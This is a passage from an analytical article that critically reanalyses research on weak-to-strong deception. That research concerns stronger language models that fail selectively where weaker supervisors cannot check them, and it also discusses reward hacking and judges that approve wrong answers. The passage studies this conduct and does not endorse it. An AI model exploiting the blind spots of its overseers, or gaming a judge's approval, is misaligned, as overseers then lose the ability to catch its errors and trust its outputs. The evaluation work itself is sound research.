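| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,491 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
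| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,802 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,500 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,722 | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The score ranged from 0.002 to 0.457, although the two models stayed the same size throughout. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a student trained with RLAIF scored 0.019 under the SFT supervisor and 0.457 under the RLHF one. On HH-RLHF, the same change of supervisor lowered the score from 0.162 to 0.073. These results don't contradict Yang and colleagues, who kept the training method fixed when they compared students, but they show that a score of this general kind can change greatly for reasons unrelated to size, and that the direction of the change can depend on the dataset.

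Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues tested, the student's variance best predicted the blind-spot score. They estimated variance by having the supervisor repeat its labelling three times and measuring how much the student's confidence varied. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between variance and blind-spot score was 0.929, where 1 would mean that both rank the settings identically. Without the extreme 0.457 result, it was 0.893. They call this exploratory, which seems right for eight settings that share two base models. Part of the link may also come from how the score is defined, since it counts confident errors and a student whose probabilities stay close to 0.5 makes none.

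A bigger reason for doubt is that these students could barely tell the better answer from the worse one, which makes them a poor test of the worry that a student may know things its supervisor does not. They made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors in 5,000 cases, where guessing would produce about 2,500, so their accuracy was between 44% and 53%. On HH-RLHF, the two students trained with RLAIF did clearly worse than chance.

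One of the supporting figures also looks wrong. For the student with the score of 0.457, Osooli and colleagues list an average confidence of 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.117, which implies a variance of 0.0137. But with a stricter cutoff, they count 847 errors on which the same student gave the correct answer a probability below 0.2, and those cases alone would contribute at least 0.0155 to the variance. The 0.291 listed for the SFT → SFT student would fit much better, so the two entries may have been swapped. Large differences among the three averaged runs could also explain the mismatch. The blind-spot scores don't depend on the standard deviation.

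### Citations without replication

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun that varies the gap and calculates the deception score. Some experiments vary the gap but use the weaker model as a judge instead of a labeller, and they measure other outcomes.

Later papers have nonetheless treated the trend as established. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models as they negotiate with each other, repeats that deception "intensifies as the capability gap grows" and suggests that a difference in intelligence creates conditions that encourage deception. One set of single runs on ten models is far too little evidence for these claims.

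*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a weaker model to train stronger ones, but as a remedy. The supervisor, which has had honesty training, gives token-by-token feedback on text the student has written. The experiments test whether the student takes harmful actions, reports them falsely and maintains the falsehood under further questioning. These tests measure deception more directly than a preference between two prewritten answers does, but they don't measure what share of the student's errors the supervisor would have missed.

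The models in another study could have provided at least a partial replication. For *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on three question-answering benchmarks under two supervisors, GPT-2 and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen-1.8B. They also trained all three models on correct labels. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the gap was about 29 percentage points with GPT-2 as supervisor and 10 with Qwen-1.8B. These models would be enough to calculate the absolute deception score, which needs no conflicting objective, at two very different gaps. Lang and colleagues were studying how to use weak labels only where the student needs them, and they reported accuracy and performance gap recovered rather than deception scores. They acknowledge that weak-to-strong deception exists, but only when discussing their study's limitations.

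Yang and colleagues have released their code, but nobody appears to have published an independent check of their work. Such checks matter even for papers published at major conferences. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined another ICLR 2025 paper, which had concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback can unintentionally train models to mislead people. They found major bugs in the code that made the training set-up unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers intended. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their findings are no reason to suspect similar faults in the work of Yang and colleagues.

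## Does the score rise only because stronger students know more?

The score rises partly because stronger students know more. A more capable student knows more of the cases that its supervisor doesn't know, so the unchecked region is larger and would contain more flips even if they fell at random. The deception score can therefore rise with the gap even if no student becomes more likely to fail where its supervisor cannot check. By a rough estimate, this effect accounts for most of the rise under implicit conflict and less than half of it under explicit conflict in the six scores that Yang and colleagues print.

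### A student that fails at random

A flip can only happen on a case that the reference student gets right. Call the number of such cases N. Three quantities then determine the score:

- p, the base share: the fraction of these N cases that lie in the unchecked region
- a, the flip rate inside the region
- b, the flip rate outside it

The region contains pN of the cases, and apN of them flip. The other (1 − p)N cases lie outside, and b(1 − p)N of those flip. So

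deception score = apN ÷ (apN + b(1 − p)N) = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p))

The number of cases cancels. If a and b are equal, they cancel too, and the score is p. A student that loses its answers at random scores p, not zero.

The invented student from earlier lost 400 of 2,800 correct answers, 120 of them in the unchecked region, so its score is 0.30 whatever the region's size. If the region holds 560 of the 2,800 cases, so that p is 0.20, the student lost 21% of its answers inside the region and 12.5% outside, which is selective failure. If the region holds 840 cases, the student lost 14% in both places. If it holds 1,120, the student lost 11% inside and 17% outside, so it lost a smaller share of its answers in the unchecked region than elsewhere.

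### A larger share of fewer failures

Two invented students each have a reference student that gets 1,000 cases right. The second is more capable than the first, so its unchecked region is twice as large, and it also loses fewer answers to the second goal.

| | Less capable student | More capable student |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the unchecked region | 200 (p = 0.20) | 400 (p = 0.40) |
| Flip rate, inside and outside | 10% | 5% |
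| Flips inside the region | 20 | 20 |
| Flips outside the region | 80 | 30 |
| Deception score | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 |

The score doubles even though the number of unchecked failures stays at 20 and neither student is selective. Only failures that the supervisor could have caught or that the student was unsure of become rarer. The second student is the better choice on harmlessness, despite its worse score.

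The score can also fall while unchecked failures become more common. Suppose a student with a base share of 0.20 loses 5% of its answers both inside and outside the region. If that makes 10 flips inside and 40 outside, the score is 0.20. A different second goal might raise the flip rates to 10% inside and 15% outside. The student would then have 20 flips inside and 120 outside, so its unchecked failures would double while its score fell to 0.14.

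Saying that unchecked errors "grow" could mean that they make up a larger share of all errors or that they happen more often. The deception score measures the share. The frequency is ap, the number of unchecked flips per case that the reference student gets right, and calculating it requires the total number of flips, which is unpublished. Under implicit conflict and GPT-2 XL's supervision, Mistral-7B scored 0.40 and OPT-2.7B scored 0.19, so Mistral-7B had fewer unchecked flips than OPT-2.7B if it had less than about half as many flips in total. Under explicit conflict, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.10, the same would be true if it had less than about a sixth as many.

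The blind-spot score of Osooli and colleagues is also a share of all the student's errors. The difference between share and frequency matters less in their experiments because every student made a similar number of errors. The lowest score corresponds to about 5 blind-spot errors and the highest to about 1,070, so share and frequency rose together. The problem of the base share remains, because a supervisor that is undecided on more cases leaves more room for blind-spot errors. Osooli and colleagues note that the pattern of the supervisor's uncertainty affects where these errors occur.

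### The selectivity ratio

The selectivity ratio, a ÷ b, shows whether a student fails disproportionately in the unchecked region by dividing the flip rate inside the region by the flip rate outside it. The ratio is 1 for a student that fails at random, 2 if an answer inside the region is twice as likely to flip as one outside, and below 1 if an answer inside is less likely to flip.

The ratio can be recovered from the score and the base share without knowing either flip rate. The share of flips outside the region is 1 minus the score, so

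score ÷ (1 − score) = ap ÷ b(1 − p) = (a ÷ b) × p ÷ (1 − p)

A quantity of the form x ÷ (1 − x) is called the odds of x. Rearranged, the equation says that

selectivity ratio = odds of the score ÷ odds of the base share

For the student with a score of 0.30 and a base share of 0.20, the odds are 0.43 and 0.25. Their ratio is 1.7, which matches 21% divided by 12.5%.

The next table gives the score for several base shares and ratios. Along each row, the region grows while the student's selectivity stays the same.

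| Selectivity ratio | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a ratio of 3, doubling the base share from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.43. The score rises by 0.18 and the base share by only 0.10, though the student is exactly as selective as before. This matters a lot for the paper's main reply to the confound.

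### Did the score outgrow the region?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the score rose because the unchecked region grew or because the students' behaviour changed. For the three SimPO students supervised by GPT-2 XL, they plotted the deception score beside the unchecked region's share of the test cases. The score had the higher "growth rate", so they concluded that the larger region makes only a limited contribution and that the primary cause is probably a greater tendency to deceive.

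The paper does not define the growth rate. Its chart plots the score and the region's share on the same vertical axis, from 0 to 0.6, so a higher growth rate most naturally means a steeper line. The score's line is steeper under both conflicts. From OPT-2.7B to Mistral-7B, the region's share rose by 0.09, while the score rose by 0.21 under implicit conflict and by 0.48 under explicit conflict.

But a constant ratio above 1 would also produce a steeper line. With a ratio of 3, the score rises faster than the base share until the base share reaches about 0.37, well beyond any region in this comparison. The steeper line is therefore good evidence that these students are selective, but not that the more capable ones are more selective.

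Comparing proportional growth would be a stricter test. If the ratio is constant and above 1, the score grows by a smaller factor than the base share. For example, the score rises only 1.7-fold, from 0.25 to 0.43, when the base share doubles. A score that grows by a larger factor than its base share therefore points to rising selectivity. Under explicit conflict, the score grew 5.8-fold while the region's share grew 2.1-fold, so the score easily passes this test. Under implicit conflict, the score grew 2.1-fold, the same as the region's share. If "growth rate" means proportional growth, the claim that the score outgrew the region doesn't hold for implicit conflict, the more realistic of the two.

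The printed values allow a rough but direct estimate of the ratio, using the region's share of all test cases in place of the unpublished base share.

| Student | Region's share of test cases | Score, explicit | Estimated ratio, explicit | Score, implicit | Estimated ratio, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
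| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 6.7 | 0.40 | 3.3 |

Under explicit conflict, the ratio rises about fivefold. OPT-2.7B was barely selective, while Mistral-7B's answers were nearly seven times as likely to flip inside the region as outside it. Under implicit conflict, all three students were similarly selective. If the ratio had stayed at 2.7 for all of them, the implicit scores would have been 0.19, 0.27 and 0.36, and the actual scores were 0.19, 0.27 and 0.40.

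The larger region thus accounts for about four fifths of the rise in the score under implicit conflict. Under explicit conflict, its share depends on which student's ratio is held fixed. The score actually rose by 0.48. The region's growth alone would have raised it by 0.11 with OPT-2.7B's ratio, or by 0.21 with Mistral-7B's.

The rise in the implicit ratio, from 2.7 to 3.3, could easily be noise. Even if each score came from 480 flips, roughly the most that the accuracy chart allows, the difference would be about 1.3 standard errors. The rise under explicit conflict would be three standard errors with as few as 50 flips per score. These figures leave out the variation between training runs.

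This comparison changed between versions of the paper. The first version used GPT-2 Large as supervisor, with four students and explicit conflict only, and described the score's growth as "much higher" than the region's. The published version added implicit conflict and described the growth as "higher", especially under explicit conflict. The softer wording fits the numbers better, but the conclusion about the primary cause stayed the same, and the evidence for it comes mainly from explicit conflict, which is the more artificial kind.

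### The right denominator

The estimates above use the region's share of all 4,000 test cases. The formula needs its share of the cases that the reference student gets right. These are related by

base share = region's share of test cases × (reference student's accuracy inside the region ÷ its overall accuracy)

The reference student is probably less accurate inside the region, because its supervisor's labels are least reliable there. The true base shares would then be somewhat smaller than the printed ones, and the true ratios somewhat larger. This could change the trend, because there is no particular reason to expect the effect to be equal for all three students.

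If OPT-2.7B's reference student is 80% as accurate inside the region as it is overall, and Mistral-7B's is 95% as accurate, the implicit ratios become 3.4 and 3.5, and the already small growth nearly disappears. If the two percentages are swapped, the ratios become 2.9 and 4.2, a rise of nearly half. Both cases seem possible, so we can't tell from the printed values whether selectivity rose at all under implicit conflict.

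The explicit result is much more robust. Its ratio still rises more than fourfold under the same two assumptions. If Mistral-7B's base share equals the printed one, the rise would disappear completely only if OPT-2.7B's reference student were about a fifth as accurate inside the region as overall, which would be far worse than guessing.

The missing counts could in principle be read from the scatter plots in the published version, which show only cases that the reference student gets right. Green dots are answers that survived the second goal, and red crosses are flips. The unchecked region is the upper left corner, where the student is confident and the supervisor is not. Dividing the number of marks in that corner by the number on the whole plot would give the base share. But thousands of marks overlap, which makes them hard to count, and the number printed above each plot is again the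 region's share of all test cases.

A more confident student moves the whole cloud upwards, dots included. Even if the crosses were just a random tenth of the dots on each plot, they would drift into this corner. Yang and colleagues treat the crosses' shift as further support for their conclusion, but it supports that conclusion only if the crosses are denser in the corner relative to the dots and that difference widens from one plot to the next.

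The supervisor was the same GPT-2 XL throughout, so the cases unknown to it didn't change. The region grew from 8% to 17% of the test cases because the students' ground-truth models reached a probability of 0.75 on more of them. This can happen without a student getting any more cases right. If its probability for a correct answer rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the case becomes known. Some of the region's growth may therefore reflect higher confidence rather than more correct answers.

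### Comparisons that hold the region fixed

Some of the experiments avoid the problem of the base share. For each pair of models, the explicit and implicit conflicts have the same reference student and unchecked region, so they also have the same base share. Dividing the odds of the explicit score by the odds of the implicit score cancels the base share and leaves the explicit selectivity ratio divided by the implicit one.

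| Student | Odds of explicit score | Odds of implicit score | Explicit ratio ÷ implicit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.38 | 0.67 | 2.1 |

OPT-2.7B was about half as selective under explicit conflict as under implicit conflict, while Mistral-7B was about twice as selective. If the size of the region explained everything, each conflict would have a constant selectivity ratio and the last column would not change, but it changes more than fourfold. So selectivity rose with capability under explicit conflict, fell under implicit conflict, or both. The first is much more likely, because the estimates above give a flat or slightly rising implicit ratio. The fourfold change is about two standard errors with 50 flips per score and 3.5 standard errors with 150 flips per score.

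The same reasoning applies to the test with a weaker explicit conflict. Halving the weight α changes neither the reference student nor the region, so the lower scores that Yang and colleagues found at α = 0.25 must come from lower selectivity.

A third comparison comes from bootstrapping, which Yang and colleagues tried as a way to reduce the problem. The supervisor trains a model of intermediate ability, which then labels the data for Mistral-7B. They tested six combinations of supervisor and intermediate model under implicit conflict, and in all six the score was lower than when the same supervisor taught Mistral-7B directly. They defined known and unknown relative to the original supervisor throughout, so the region stayed the same size and its size cannot explain the drop.

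The base share may still have changed, because it depends on which cases the reference student gets right. If the reference student also learned from the intermediate model, as a fair comparison requires, the better labels probably helped it inside the region, which would raise the base share and the score. The score fell instead, which suggests that selectivity fell when a closer teacher was placed between supervisor and student. This is the best sign in the paper that the gap affects selectivity under implicit conflict too. However, the intermediate model labelled a different set of examples from the one used in direct supervision, so Mistral-7B's training data changed along with its teacher.

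These estimates all come from three of the 21 supervisor-student pairs trained with SimPO, and the three share one supervisor. The published version gives no region shares for reward modelling or DPO. In reward modelling, GPT-2 XL was right on about 96% of cases or more, so its unchecked region was probably small. If the base share was 0.10, a score of 0.20 would imply a selectivity ratio of 2.25, and if it was 0.05, a ratio of 4.75. These students were therefore probably selective too, but the scores alone don't show whether they became more selective as they improved.

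### A rising ratio without a change in behaviour

Even the selectivity ratio has a weakness, because it compares the unchecked region with the other three regions combined. Those three may have very different flip rates, and their proportions change as the student becomes more capable.

In this last invented example, both students have the same flip rate within each of the four regions. The reference student again gets 1,000 cases right, and the supervisor gets 800 of those right.

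| Region | Flip rate | Less capable student: cases (flips) | More capable student: cases (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | 2% | 700 (14) | 750 (15) |
| Only the supervisor knows | 10% | 100 (10) | 50 (5) |
| Neither knows | 20% | 100 (20) | 50 (10) |
| Only the student knows (unchecked) | 10% | 100 (10) | 150 (15) |
| All | | 1,000 (54) | 1,000 (45) |

The score rises from 10 ÷ 54, or 0.19, to 15 ÷ 45, or 0.33, and the selectivity ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.8, even though a case in any given region is exactly as likely to flip as before. The more capable student is unsure of fewer cases, so cases outside the unchecked region are less likely to flip on average. This lowers b, which raises the ratio.

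An effect of this size would more than account for the change from 2.7 to 3.3 under implicit conflict. It could also explain part of the explicit rise, since the two conflicts may flip the student's uncertain cases at different rates, a difference that comparing the conflicts doesn't cancel. But it could produce the whole explicit rise only if the mixture alone cut the average flip rate outside the region to about a fifth of its former level. That would require nearly all the outside flips to fall on cases the student was unsure of, and those cases to become about a fifth as common. The printed values do not rule this out, but it seems unlikely because all three students were fairly accurate to begin with.

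A better comparison would leave out the cases the student doesn't know. In the example, the flip rate is 10% where only the student knows the answer and 2% where the supervisor does too. The ratio is 5 for both students, as it should be, since they behave the same way. Ideally the comparison would also match cases by the student's exact confidence, because an answer held at 0.76 is easier to overturn than one held at 0.99, and the student is often only just confident on the cases that puzzle its supervisor. On the scatter plots, this means comparing the upper left corner with the upper right, one narrow band of student confidence at a time. If the crosses were still denser on the left, and increasingly so for more capable students, neither greater knowledge nor greater confidence could explain the trend.

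## What in the training could push a stronger student's errors into the unchecked region?

By the estimates above, students under implicit conflict lost answers inside the unchecked region at about three times the rate outside it. Under explicit conflict, the most capable student lost them at nearly seven times the rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger students can tell where their supervisor's knowledge ends. More mundane causes are also possible. The supervisor's low-confidence labels may leave the student only barely right, the explicit conflict may act mainly on the supervisor's mistakes, and the student may learn some of the supervisor's confident errors. All these causes could operate together, but not all of them would make selectivity grow with the gap.

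### Answers that are only just right

In reward modelling, the reference student trains to match the supervisor's probability w on each case. If it matches perfectly, its probability on every case known to the supervisor is 0.75 or higher, at least 0.25 above the 0.50 it needs to count as right. On cases unknown to the supervisor, its right answers are less than 0.25 above that threshold. A second goal that lowered every probability by 0.10 would turn right answers wrong only where the probability was between 0.50 and 0.60, and all of those cases are unknown to the supervisor.

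The training loss favours the same pattern. Moving the student's probability from w to some other value c raises the cross-entropy by

w ln(w ÷ c) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w) ÷ (1 − c))

Suppose lowering c to 0.45 would help with the second goal. Where the supervisor's label is 0.55, this adds 0.020 to the loss for mismatching the label. Where the label is 0.95, it adds 0.59, about 29 times as much. Training that minimises the sum of the two losses will therefore tend to depart from the supervisor's labels first where they are near 0.5.

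SimPO trains the student only on which answer the supervisor picked, but groups of similar cases carry much the same information. If the supervisor picks the right answer in 55 out of 100 cases that the student cannot tell apart, the labels nearly cancel and leave the student with a small margin. With a margin as small as the reference student's 0.03 in the electricity example, almost any change in training could flip the answer, even one unrelated to harm.

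A weaker supervisor produces more unsure labels, so widening the gap by weakening the supervisor should make thin margins more common. If the student improves and the supervisor stays the same, the labels don't change, but the measured selectivity can still rise. For example, a reference student might get 1,000 cases right, 200 of them by thin margins on cases the supervisor doesn't know, and a second goal might flip half of those 200. A less capable student would know 100 of the 200 after training on correct labels, and a more capable one would know 160. If the flips are spread evenly, the deception score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the selectivity ratio from 9 to 21, even though both students gave the same answers before and after the conflict.

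Thin margins are partly a product of the loss function. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared standard cross-entropy with a reverse form that swaps the roles of the two models' probabilities:

reverse cross-entropy = −c ln w − (1 − c) ln(1 − w)

This is linear in c and lowest at c = 1 whenever w is above 0.5. A label of 0.55 therefore pushes the student towards certainty rather than 0.55. Xu and colleagues found that the reverse form is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty and that combining the two losses consistently improved the student. If thin margins explain the selective failures, the combined loss should reduce those failures too.

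### A loss that multiplies the supervisor's mistakes

Under SimPO, the explicit conflict's extra term applies only while the student ranks a pair wrongly. The term therefore disappears once the student has learned a correct label, but it remains when the student has followed a wrong one, which then counts one and a half times as much as it would without the conflict.

The lasting pressure therefore falls mostly on training cases that the supervisor got wrong, and the test cases that resemble them are mostly unknown to the supervisor. This effect should grow as the gap between student and supervisor widens, because a more capable student makes fewer mistakes of its own, so a larger share of its errors during training comes from the supervisor's labels. A less capable student also gets many correctly labelled cases wrong, which spreads the extra term over all four regions.

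This explanation fits the reported results well. The estimated selectivity ratio rose about fivefold under explicit conflict but only slightly under implicit conflict, which has no such term. The explanation also fits the lower scores at α = 0.25, where a learned mistake counts 1.25 times instead of 1.5.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix. They expected that training only on correct, confident labels would largely solve the problem under explicit conflict, because a strong student would rarely get such cases wrong during training. The extra loss would then rarely apply, so they tested the idea mainly under implicit conflict. Their reasoning seems right, but it implies that much of the selectivity under explicit conflict comes from the rule for applying the extra loss, and the explicit-conflict results are the best evidence that selectivity rises with capability.

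### Confident errors in the labels

The supervisor is confidently wrong on some of the cases it does not know, and Osooli and colleagues leave these out of their definition of the blind spot. On these cases, the student is trained on a wrong label. If the student copies the error, the reference student gets the case wrong too, so the case cannot count as a flip. A confident error can affect the score only if the reference student does not fully copy it.

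Burns and colleagues found that on test cases from language benchmarks and reward modelling, when the supervisor was wrong, larger students gave the same answer less often than smaller ones did. In chess, overall agreement between student and supervisor also fell as students grew. A larger student might be expected to copy its supervisor more faithfully because it has more capacity, but Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

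The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that.

Given this finding, the deception score would fall as students improve if copying alone drove it. But a student that copies fewer errors also has more right answers that the second goal can flip. Suppose the supervisor is confidently wrong on 100 test cases. A less capable reference student copies 80 of the errors and gets 20 cases right, while a more capable one copies 50 and gets 50 right. If the second goal flips half of each student's right answers, the less capable student has 10 flips and the more capable one has 25.

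If larger reference students resist more of the supervisor's errors, they are probably relatively more accurate inside the region. Under that assumption, the earlier estimates of selectivity show almost no growth in the implicit ratio. The assumption may not hold for these students, because many of the SimPO students did worse than their supervisors, while the students that Burns and colleagues trained almost always did better.

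They also found that when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell well before it had seen all the data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Accuracy typically kept rising when the gap was small. Stopping training at the best moment, which is possible only with access to the correct answers, raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. This is compatible with the earlier result because a large student starts with more knowledge that contradicts the labels, so it can lose more of that knowledge in training and still end up with fewer copied errors than a small one.

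### Can a student detect its supervisor's limits?

Yang and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with two drugs. During training, the student learns that the supervisor doesn't recognise amphetamine. It infers that the supervisor won't recognise methamphetamine either, and later misbehaves on that case. Under preference training, where the labels carry no probabilities, the student would have to infer the supervisor's limits from the pattern of right and wrong labels.

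A capable student could plausibly learn where the supervisor is unreliable, because a model that already gets many answers right has the information it needs to detect wrong labels. But that doesn't give it an incentive to fail there. The supervisor in these experiments never inspects the student's answers, so the student avoids no penalty by placing its errors where the supervisor can't check them. The training loss does penalize errors less where labels are unsure or wrong, but that is the thin-margin explanation again, and it doesn't require the student to model the supervisor.

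A milder version of the hypothesis predicts that selectivity will grow with the gap between student and supervisor. A more capable student may distinguish smaller groups of cases, and so give up its answers where labels are unreliable without changing its answers to similar cases. This would be a change in behaviour, but not evidence of intent.

The two explanations make different predictions for cases where the reference student was equally confident. If thin margins are the whole cause, answers that the reference student gave with 0.60 confidence should flip equally often whether or not the supervisor knew them. If they flip more often when the supervisor didn't know them, that would suggest the student has also learned something about where the labels are unreliable. The published scatter plots can't be used to test this, because their axes show the confidence of the models trained on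 correct labels, not that of the reference student.

### Three changes to the supervision

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of lowering the score, mainly to find a remedy. Each changed the labels differently, so the results are also evidence about the cause. They ran these tests under implicit conflict, so the results give little evidence about the extra term in the explicit loss.

| Change | Training method | Effect on the labels | Effect on the score |
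|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only correct, confident labels | SimPO | Removes wrong and unsure labels, leaving fewer examples | No effective reduction |
| Give unsure labels less weight | Reward modelling | Weakens unsure labels but keeps confident errors | Limited reduction |
| Train through an intermediate model | SimPO | Supplies labels from a more capable teacher | Lower in all six combinations |

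For the first test, the researchers discarded every training case where the supervisor gave the correct answer a probability below 0.75, and cut the helpfulness data to the same number of examples. This filter is useful only as an experiment, because it requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. No wrong harmlessness labels remained, so learned label errors cannot explain the scores that persisted. This is good evidence that such errors are not the main cause under implicit conflict.

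Yang and colleagues conclude that "deeper mechanisms" must be involved, and suggest that a student may infer the supervisor's weak areas from the kinds of cases that are missing. A simpler possibility is that the student gets less practice on the missing cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on easy puzzles, but on hard ones they did about the same as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. There was no weak supervisor whose weak areas the models could have inferred. The effect may depend on the task, because large models trained on easy language examples often performed well.

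The filter also shortens training. If it keeps 1,000 of the 4,000 cases, one pass in batches of 32 takes about 31 updates instead of 125, which could leave many answers with small margins. The deception score is a share, so the filter could have prevented many failures without lowering it.

Burns and colleagues got a similarly weak result when they kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This improved the student's accuracy when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not once 70% to 80% were.

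The second test multiplied the loss on each case by |2w − 1|, which gives a label of 0.55 a weight of 0.10 and a label of 0.95 a weight of 0.90. A confidently wrong label of 0.05 also gets a weight of 0.90, so the weighting barely reduces the effect of the supervisor's worst errors. The target for an unsure case is still 0.55, with a smaller penalty for missing it. In the earlier calculation, pushing the student down to 0.45 now adds 0.002 to the loss where the label is 0.55 and 0.53 where it is 0.95. The second increase is about 265 times the first, compared with 29 times before the weighting. The thin-margin explanation therefore gives little reason to expect this method to work, unless the student's own knowledge takes over where the labels have less weight.

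The intermediate model helped more. Yang and colleagues say this is because its knowledge covers some cases that the original supervisor's doesn't, so the student can't deceive it as easily in those cases. But better labels would also widen the student's margins and leave it fewer errors to learn, so every explanation predicts the same improvement.

Filtering out bad labels did little, while supplying better ones lowered the score. This suggests that the quality of the student's training on these cases matters more than whether the labels reveal the supervisor's ignorance. This evidence is only tentative because the training examples changed along with the teacher.

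### When disagreement is an improvement

A supervisor that can't judge an answer can still notice that the student disagrees with it, and growing disagreement might look like a warning. But when there are only two possible answers and the models disagree, one of them must be right. If they disagree on a fraction D of cases, and the student is right in a fraction q of those, then

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = D × (2q − 1)

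If the student and its supervisor disagree on 10% of cases, the student is 6 percentage points ahead when q is 0.8 and 4 points behind when q is 0.3.

Under some conditions, disagreement is guaranteed to be an improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for models that predict numbers and whose error is the average squared distance from the truth. They call the average squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions the misfit, and show that

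student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, for example, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof treats every function the student could learn as a point in a set. The set must be convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in it is also in it, and it must contain the true function. Training on the supervisor's labels selects the point in the set closest to the supervisor. From that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth are at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth therefore exceeds the student's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over the supervisor matched the misfit almost exactly.

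*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used in classification. Xu and colleagues then removed the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth. Their version adds a remainder to the inequality, so disagreement guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than the remainder. In one example, a form of linear regression, the remainder disappears as the student grows but the misfit does not, so disagreement can become a better sign of improvement as the gap between student and supervisor widens.

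Without such conditions, the same disagreement can mean that the student is better or worse than its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two imaginary worlds in which the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical and only the truth differs. The misfit between labels and predictions is 1 in both worlds. The student is worse than its supervisor in the first, with an error of 4.25 against 3.25, and better in the second, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. No amount of unlabelled data could distinguish the two worlds.

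A student's disagreement with its supervisor can also reflect useful knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates complementary knowledge (what each model has learned that the other hasn't) as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. Many of the student's gains over its supervisor should therefore appear in the unchecked region, along with the losses that the deception score counts.

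When a student has a conflicting objective, misfit no longer guarantees gain. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues applies to a student that fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, which roughly describes the reference student, but a student with a second goal is also fitting something else. Its failures also need not increase its disagreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor prefers the wrong answer, a student that flips from the right answer to the wrong one comes to agree with the supervisor, as happened in the electricity example. Checking only for disagreement there would have flagged the reference student's correct answer and missed the later failure.

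## Do other experiments that vary the gap show the same growth?

Other experiments partly support the trend that Yang and colleagues reported. Students consistently win approval for more wrong answers when the judge gets weaker, but the results conflict when the student gets stronger and the judge stays the same. Two studies of language models found about the same amount of exploitation at every student size, and a third found small differences in both directions. The clearest growth comes from small networks trained in simulators.

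### Approval without being right

These studies measure how far a student gains approval without being right, which is related to the deception score but simpler. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a clear vocabulary for it. An accepted error is a response that the judge approves although it is wrong. They track two quantities:

- acceptance probability: the chance that the judge approves a response
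- hacked share: the chance that an approved response is wrong

The frequency of accepted errors is the product of the two, so the hacked share, like the deception score, can fall while accepted errors become more common.

The proportion of a student's wrong answers that the judge approves is more similar to the deception score, because both measure the share of errors that the supervisor would miss. But the deception score counts only errors that a conflicting objective introduces, and only on questions that a copy of the student trained on correct labels answers correctly. The studies below count every wrong answer, including those the student could not have got right.

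Unlike the original supervisor, the judge also reads the student's own answers during reinforcement learning and rewards the ones it rates highly. If it misses an error, training reinforces that error. This gives the student an incentive that was missing from the original experiments, so any tendency for stronger students to fail where nobody can check should be easier to find here.

Detecting these errors still requires an independent source of truth. Moya and colleagues prove that when the judge never changes and approves every right answer, the training record looks the same whether or not some of the approved answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect the errors from that record alone. Researchers therefore score the student against something outside its reward, such as an answer key, hidden tests or a panel of stronger models.

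Here, "student" means the model being trained, even when it is less capable than its judge. Most of these papers call it the "policy".

### A student that overtakes its judge

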